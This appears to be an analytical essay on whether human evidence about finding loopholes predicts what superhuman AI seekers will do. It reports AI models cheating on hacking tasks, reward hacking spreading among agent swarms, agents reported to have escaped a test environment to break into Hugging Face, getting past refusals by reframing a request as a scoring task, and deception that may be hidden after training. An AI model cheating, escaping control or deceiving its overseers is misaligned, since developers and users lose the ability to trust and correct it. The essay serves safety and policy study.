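Telling AI models not to cheat reduces cheating, as it does with people. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. This was a larger reduction than the honour-code reminder achieved in the British experiment with online tests. The remaining cheating shifted from one method to another, much as attackers in Amazon's contest moved to whatever still worked. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, but each made only 23 attempts per set of instructions, so some of those increases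 may be due to chance.

AI systems can also cheat by going outside the test. InternetUA reports that in July, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Cawley (2026) is headlined *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which is a natural inference about high-stakes work. An Anthropic study from August, which InternetUA also mentions, gives this some support. Models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Gray Swan's rates on ordinary tasks can't establish how the same models would behave when more is at stake.

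### An amateur beats a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, the roles have been reversed, with people finding a way to beat a superhuman AI. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the new program.

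Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play, the Financial Times reported in 2023.

Amateurs beat the specialised program, which beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, and no set of Elo ratings can describe such a cycle. The specialised program was far less capable than KataGo at Go in general, but it could practise against an opponent that never changed, so it had the seeker's usual advantages of moving second and having plenty of time.

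The weakness proved hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was extra training on positions of this kind, which KataGo's developers had already given it. Newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against that version, and 81% and 78% against the other two. Most successful attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo's developers knew what was wrong and could train the program on as many examples as they liked, but it learned to handle those examples better than it learned the general idea.

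More capable seekers usually do better. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* found in 2025 that attacks by one language model on another succeed more often the more capable the attacker is relative to its target. The Go games show that this is only a tendency. They suggest that people might be able to stop a superhuman seeker by exploiting its blind spots, but also that a superhuman AI used as a guard could be beaten in the same way.

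### What people don't do

Speedrunning moderators and exam invigilators would recognize much of this behavior. Seekers carry useful ideas from one rule system to the next, switch methods when a designer blocks one, and find loopholes faster than anyone fixes them. Entrants in hacking contests had already shown that AI can speed up the search for loopholes.

One new feature is how easily cheating spreads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents, based on six leading models, could see one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% also cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

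Agents based on the same model behave much alike, so if one is inclined to use a particular cheat, most of the others probably are too. Catching the first agent to cheat may not help much if the others have already seen how the cheat works. People also copy one another, but presumably less uniformly.

The same uniformity can also help the designer, because training one model to cheat less changes every copy of it. No exam board can do this with its candidates. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% in Gray Swan's tests, so developers have plenty of room to change the rate, though they may not yet know how to do so reliably.

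AI systems may also search in places where people wouldn't think to look. Lenat attributed part of Eurisko's success to its lack of common sense. Human players designed fleets that would make sense in a real war, while the program started with few assumptions about what a fleet should look like. Today's language models learn from human writing and have presumably picked up many human assumptions, as the airline plan's familiar travel tips suggest. But training that rewards only results can lead a model away from those assumptions, and a designer who still holds them will struggle to predict what the model will do.

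## Which findings about people carry over to superhuman seekers?

AI systems have so far beaten people at finding loopholes mostly through speed, low cost and patience, and only sometimes through greater skill. Using the human evidence to judge a seeker more skilled than everyone takes an argument with four premises:

1. A person has defeated the rule system.
2. The AI system is at least as good as that person at every skill the attack needed.
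3. It has the same access, meaning the same information, tools and opportunities.
4. It has a reason to attack.

If the first three are true, the AI system can defeat the rules too. The fourth gives it a reason to try.

A person who beat a rule system may have been lucky. In the SaTML contest, only 4% of chats extracted the secret, so someone who succeeded once might well fail on the next try. Luck matters less to a seeker that can make thousands of attempts. The designer may also have changed the rules after the person succeeded. Massachusetts no longer sells Cash WinFall tickets, so that case now shows only what kind of flaw to look for.

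An AI system that is more capable overall may still lack one skill that an attack needs. Amateurs, for example, have beaten a superhuman Go program with a trick it failed to detect. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested AI models on 36 known American schemes for reducing tax. One model invented a scheme that appears to be new and workable. But when the researchers changed a step in each known scheme so that the scheme could no longer work, three leading models still judged between 12 and 20 of the 36 to be viable. A tax expert would have rejected them all. Those models are now old, but a newer one could also be better at inventing loopholes than at checking them. In software, a seeker can run an attack to see whether it works, but a taxpayer may wait years for an audit to test a scheme.

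Access is the premise that designers can influence most easily. An AI system can't carry a test weapon through an airport, and one without an internet connection can't break into a bank's website. But these limits don't always last. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions websites where AI agents can already hire people to act for them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had started in a controlled test environment.

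Motive is harder to rule out, because it can come from the AI system or from the person using it. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) considers both AI systems told to find loopholes and those that exploit them unprompted while pursuing another goal. He thinks unprompted exploitation is more dangerous, because people might never notice it. But a model that rarely cheats on its own might still look for loopholes when a user asks, and refusals don't reliably prevent this. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, models often refused when researchers asked them outright for weaknesses in a regulation. When the researchers instead gave them a scoring system and asked for the best result, the models almost never refused, and they found the weaknesses.

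### When people fail

If people fail to defeat a rule system, a more capable seeker may still succeed. Herley (2016) makes a similar point about computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, writing that things "can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". No number of failed attacks proves that a system is secure.

Herley points out that this also makes it impossible to prove a safeguard unnecessary. If nobody breaks in after a company drops a password rule, someone still might later. Designers therefore have a reason to keep every old rule and add new ones. Schneier expects AI to find loopholes wherever many rules interact, so adding a rule for every worry may create some loopholes while closing others.

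How much a human failure tells us about superhuman seekers depends on why people failed. If a thousand people can't open a safe because none of them has thought of the right trick, a cleverer seeker might open it at once. If they can't open it because the combination is a random 30-digit number, being cleverer won't help anyone guess it. A cleverer seeker would have to attack something else, such as the hinges or the person who knows the number.

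### Sorting the findings

The table shows how far each kind of finding about people applies to a superhuman seeker, assuming the seeker has the necessary access and tries as hard as the people did.

| Finding about people | Does it carry over? | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loophole exists | Yes, until the rules change | The list of loopholes is too short | A better seeker can find more |
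| Break rate | As a minimum | Too low | A better seeker succeeds more often |
| Detection rate | Poorly | Usually too high | A better seeker hides better |
| Time to first break | As a maximum | Too long | AI searches faster, with many copies |
| Effect of deterrents | Poorly | Could be either way | An AI system may not care about punishment |
| Fitted curve | Only within the range of human skill | Could be either way | No human data test it beyond that range |

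Even the minimum and maximum fail if the AI system lacks a skill that the human seekers had.

Cheating can seem rare because it is well hidden. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean while the authorities caught many of his rivals using banned drugs. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career and had run an exceptionally sophisticated operation to hide it. Karnofsky uses this case in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* to illustrate a problem with training AI systems to be honest. If developers see less deception after training, the system may have become more honest or just better at deceiving them.

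Loophole seeking could also be easier to detect in AI systems than in people. A developer can record everything a system writes and run the system through the same test a thousand times. How much this helps depends on whether the system can distinguish the test from ordinary use.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests deterrents directly by multiplying the penalties in simulated regulations by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole, but even at 20 times the normal level, the model found most of the known ones. The penalties applied to conduct that the regulations already punished, and a loophole is a way to avoid such penalties, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that AI is less sensitive to punishment than people are. A heavier fine for tax evasion could likewise make legal avoidance more attractive to a human taxpayer. The researchers also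 ask readers to interpret their results on defences narrowly.

### Speed, copies, fear and habits of thought

AI systems differ from people in speed as well as skill, and speed affects every finding that depends on calendar time. Players took 21 years to find the jump to the credits in *Ocarina of Time*, but they spent only a small part of that time searching. Schneier expects AI to cut searches that take people months or years to days, hours or even seconds. The gain is smaller when each attempt has to wait for an outside event, such as a court's decision or the next tax return.

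Copies of an AI system can share a discovery immediately, while human bounty hunters compete with one another. But a thousand copies may all notice much the same flaws. Kolt similarly expects agents built on a handful of underlying models to act in highly correlated ways. Compared with a thousand equally skilled people, the copies might find fewer different loopholes but use each one in far more places at once.

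An AI system may also have no fear of punishment. Schneier notes that even sociopaths worry about their reputation or about being punished. Kolt considers penalties for AI agents, such as confiscating their assets, barring them from certain activities or destroying them. But developers may not want to build agents whose assets can be confiscated, and people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Nobody knows whether such threats would change an agent's behaviour. Deterrents should work better on the people who deploy the agent, since they can fear prison, provided a court can hold them responsible for what it did.

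Kolt's alternative is an agent that treats the law as a duty and respects its purpose as well as its wording. This would deal with loopholes directly, because they depend on a difference between what a law says and what it is for. It is unclear whether anyone can build such an agent or tell it apart from one that only behaves well during tests.

Rules also rely on unstated habits of thought that people share. In Schneier's example, a person asked to get coffee wouldn't buy a coffee plantation or grab a stranger's cup, but an AI system might consider both. His 2021 claim that an AI "doesn't understand the abstract concept of cheating" is too strong for current models. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that a model asked to criticise its own plans flagged 37% of its loopholes as exploitative. It was much better at recognising loopholes with an obvious legal or ethical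 problem than those that relied on vague procedures. Language models therefore have some of the human sense of what a rule is for, but a designer can't count on it.

### Two curves that agree about people

Even excellent data about people can fit opposite predictions about a superhuman seeker. Suppose researchers collect many similar rule systems, record how often people break one in a single attempt, and rate the seekers on the Elo scale. The best people reach 2400.

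Perhaps every system has a loophole, which is as hard to find as an opponent rated 3200 is to beat. Or perhaps only one system in five has a loophole, but it is easier to find, with a rating of 2920. For a seeker rated s, the break rates would be

every system flawed: 1 / (1 + 10^((3200 − s)/400))

one in five flawed: 0.2 / (1 + 10^((2920 − s)/400))

| Seeker's rating | Break rate if every system is flawed | Break rate if one in five is flawed |
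|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2400 (best people) | 0.99% | 0.95% |
| 2800 | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| 3200 | 50% | 17% |
| 3600 | 91% | 20% |
| 4000 | 99% | 20% |

The two curves are almost identical at human skill levels. Researchers would need more than half a million single attempts by the best people to tell them apart by the usual statistical standard. But a seeker rated 3600 would break nearly all the systems under one curve and a fifth of them under the other. The speedrunning records are similarly inconclusive, since they fit both a curve that levels off above zero and one that doesn't.

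A better experiment would have the best people attack each system many times. With 100 independent attempts per system, they would break about 63% of the systems if all were flawed, but only about 20% if one in five was, so researchers could tell the two cases apart with a few dozen systems. This plan depends on the attempts being independent. If people's shared habits of thought make them all overlook the same loophole, a hundred attempts may reveal little more than one would, and flawed systems will appear sound.

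### Lessons from mice

Some writers on AI risk doubt that studying weaker minds can show much about stronger ones. Karnofsky compares AI safety research to studying human medicine "by experimenting only on lab mice". His concern was the use of weak AI systems as stand-ins for stronger ones, but using people as stand-ins raises much the same problem. He considered the problem with weak AI systems temporary, because researchers would eventually have more capable ones to study.

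His worry about AI systems far beyond human ability is harder to answer. He compares preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials, since nobody has observed anything vastly more capable than people. Methods that make human-like AI safe might fail on such a system without anyone noticing.

Cotra's *Appendices*, which accompanies an essay on AI takeover, has a more extreme version of the mouse comparison, credited to Buck Shlegeris. Some aliens learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years and want to know whether the humans will conquer them. Experiments on mice would hardly help, and the aliens would probably do better to reason from what they already believed. Cotra thinks small AI models are more informative than the mice would be, partly because the models can talk, but she takes the comparison more seriously than most AI researchers seem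 to.

These comparisons are good reason to distrust estimates of what a superhuman seeker will want or how often it will succeed. They are less effective against the argument that it could succeed where people have. If the aliens saw mice chew through the wall of a grain store, they could reasonably expect humans to get in too. People are also much better stand-ins for language models, which learn from human writing, than mice are for people. Karnofsky himself expects research on capable AI systems to resemble the social sciences, where subjects may know they are being studied.

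### Ceilings and proofs

Greater ability stops helping once the other side plays perfectly, as in noughts and crosses. A designer can sometimes play perfectly by making a rule system small enough to check completely. If permission to enter a building depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible cases, and a person could check them all. With 50 such facts, there are about 10^15, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 36 years.

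A mathematical proof can cover all cases without checking each one, but only under its assumptions. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers proved that information could move through it only in ways its security policy allowed. Five years later, a processor flaw called Spectre violated that property by leaking information through the hardware, which the proof didn't cover. The review also describes two bugs in other formally verified software. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, and the other because the proof relied on a false axiom.

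Proofs are still useful because a seeker, however clever, can get around a correct one only by finding a false assumption or a result that the specification failed to forbid. Designers can usually check a list of assumptions more easily than a whole program, but the list contains only the assumptions somebody thought to write down.

Proving anything about laws is much harder, because somebody first has to translate them into a formal language. Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt that this can scale, since translating even a few sections of tax law takes a lot of work. An AI system might do the translation, but the proof would then depend on the translation being accurate.

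### Better designers

Human contests can also exaggerate how easily professional rule systems would be broken, because contest designers are often amateurs working under tight limits. But contest break rates are too low as forecasts for superhuman seekers, because human seekers are less capable. Nobody has measured either error well enough to correct for it. Results for professional designers also vary widely, from the guards at nuclear sites, who stopped nearly every mock attack, to the AI companies whose models were all broken in the 2026 contest.

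### Lawmakers with AI

Designers will use AI as well, which could offset some of the seekers' advantage. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, quotes a thought experiment by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would have an unfair advantage in court, but Zuckerberg expects that if everybody had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today. Rinehart is sceptical. Two sides in court also argue about the same law at the same time, so the thought experiment leaves out an important advantage of loophole seekers, which is that they move second.

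American export controls on AI chips show how this contest works between people. In 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips above certain technical limits, and Nvidia designed versions that fell just within them. The government tightened the rules in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip to comply. The company didn't need superhuman skill, because the rules specified exactly what it had to stay below.

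Lawmakers do have some advantages, since they can draft a law in private and have the best available AI search it for loopholes before anyone can exploit them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* suggests testing new rules this way, with experts checking the results. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) notes that only a handful of studies had tried to find tax loopholes before people could use them, so there may be a lot of easy progress to make.

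Lawmakers can also use a licensing system that forbids everything except approved activities. This leaves fewer gaps than a list of prohibitions, but it restricts freedom considerably. Many countries have broad anti-avoidance rules that let a court cancel the tax benefit of an artificial arrangement even if it follows the letter of the law. These rules work well when unusual cases are rare, but if AI helps thousands of companies each devise a plausible arrangement, courts could take years to review them.

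Schneier expects defenders to win in the end, in both software and law, because they can use AI to find flaws before releasing a program or passing a bill. But he expects a dangerous transition, since seekers will use the same tools on old programs and laws that nobody has tested this way. His case seems stronger for software because companies can often update it within days, while even a new law has to withstand AI systems that didn't exist when lawmakers tested it.

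AI advice creates more work too. Suppose a tax agency's model proposes 1,000 schemes, of which 50 would work. OpenAI's o3, which Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested, accepted as viable 35 of 36 working schemes and 12 of 36 that had been altered so they would fail. Screening at those rates would leave the agency's experts with about 49 working schemes and 317 useless ones. Taxpayers would have to sort through their own lists, but they can apply a lower standard, because under American law someone who discloses a scheme with a "reasonable basis" may avoid penalties even if it later fails in court.

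The designer also has to trust its AI. Kolt warns that AI systems could loosen the laws governing them if they help write or enforce those laws. AI systems already contribute to some of their own rules. For example, Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to its constitution for Claude.

Even with trustworthy AI, lawmakers might find loopholes as fast as seekers do and still fall behind, because they have to agree on a repair and pass it. Suppose taxpayers find a new loophole every six months and the government takes two years to close each one. On average, four are open at any time. If AI makes the search 100 times as fast and the supply of loopholes doesn't run out, the average rises to 400. To get back to four, the government would have to close each loophole in about a week.
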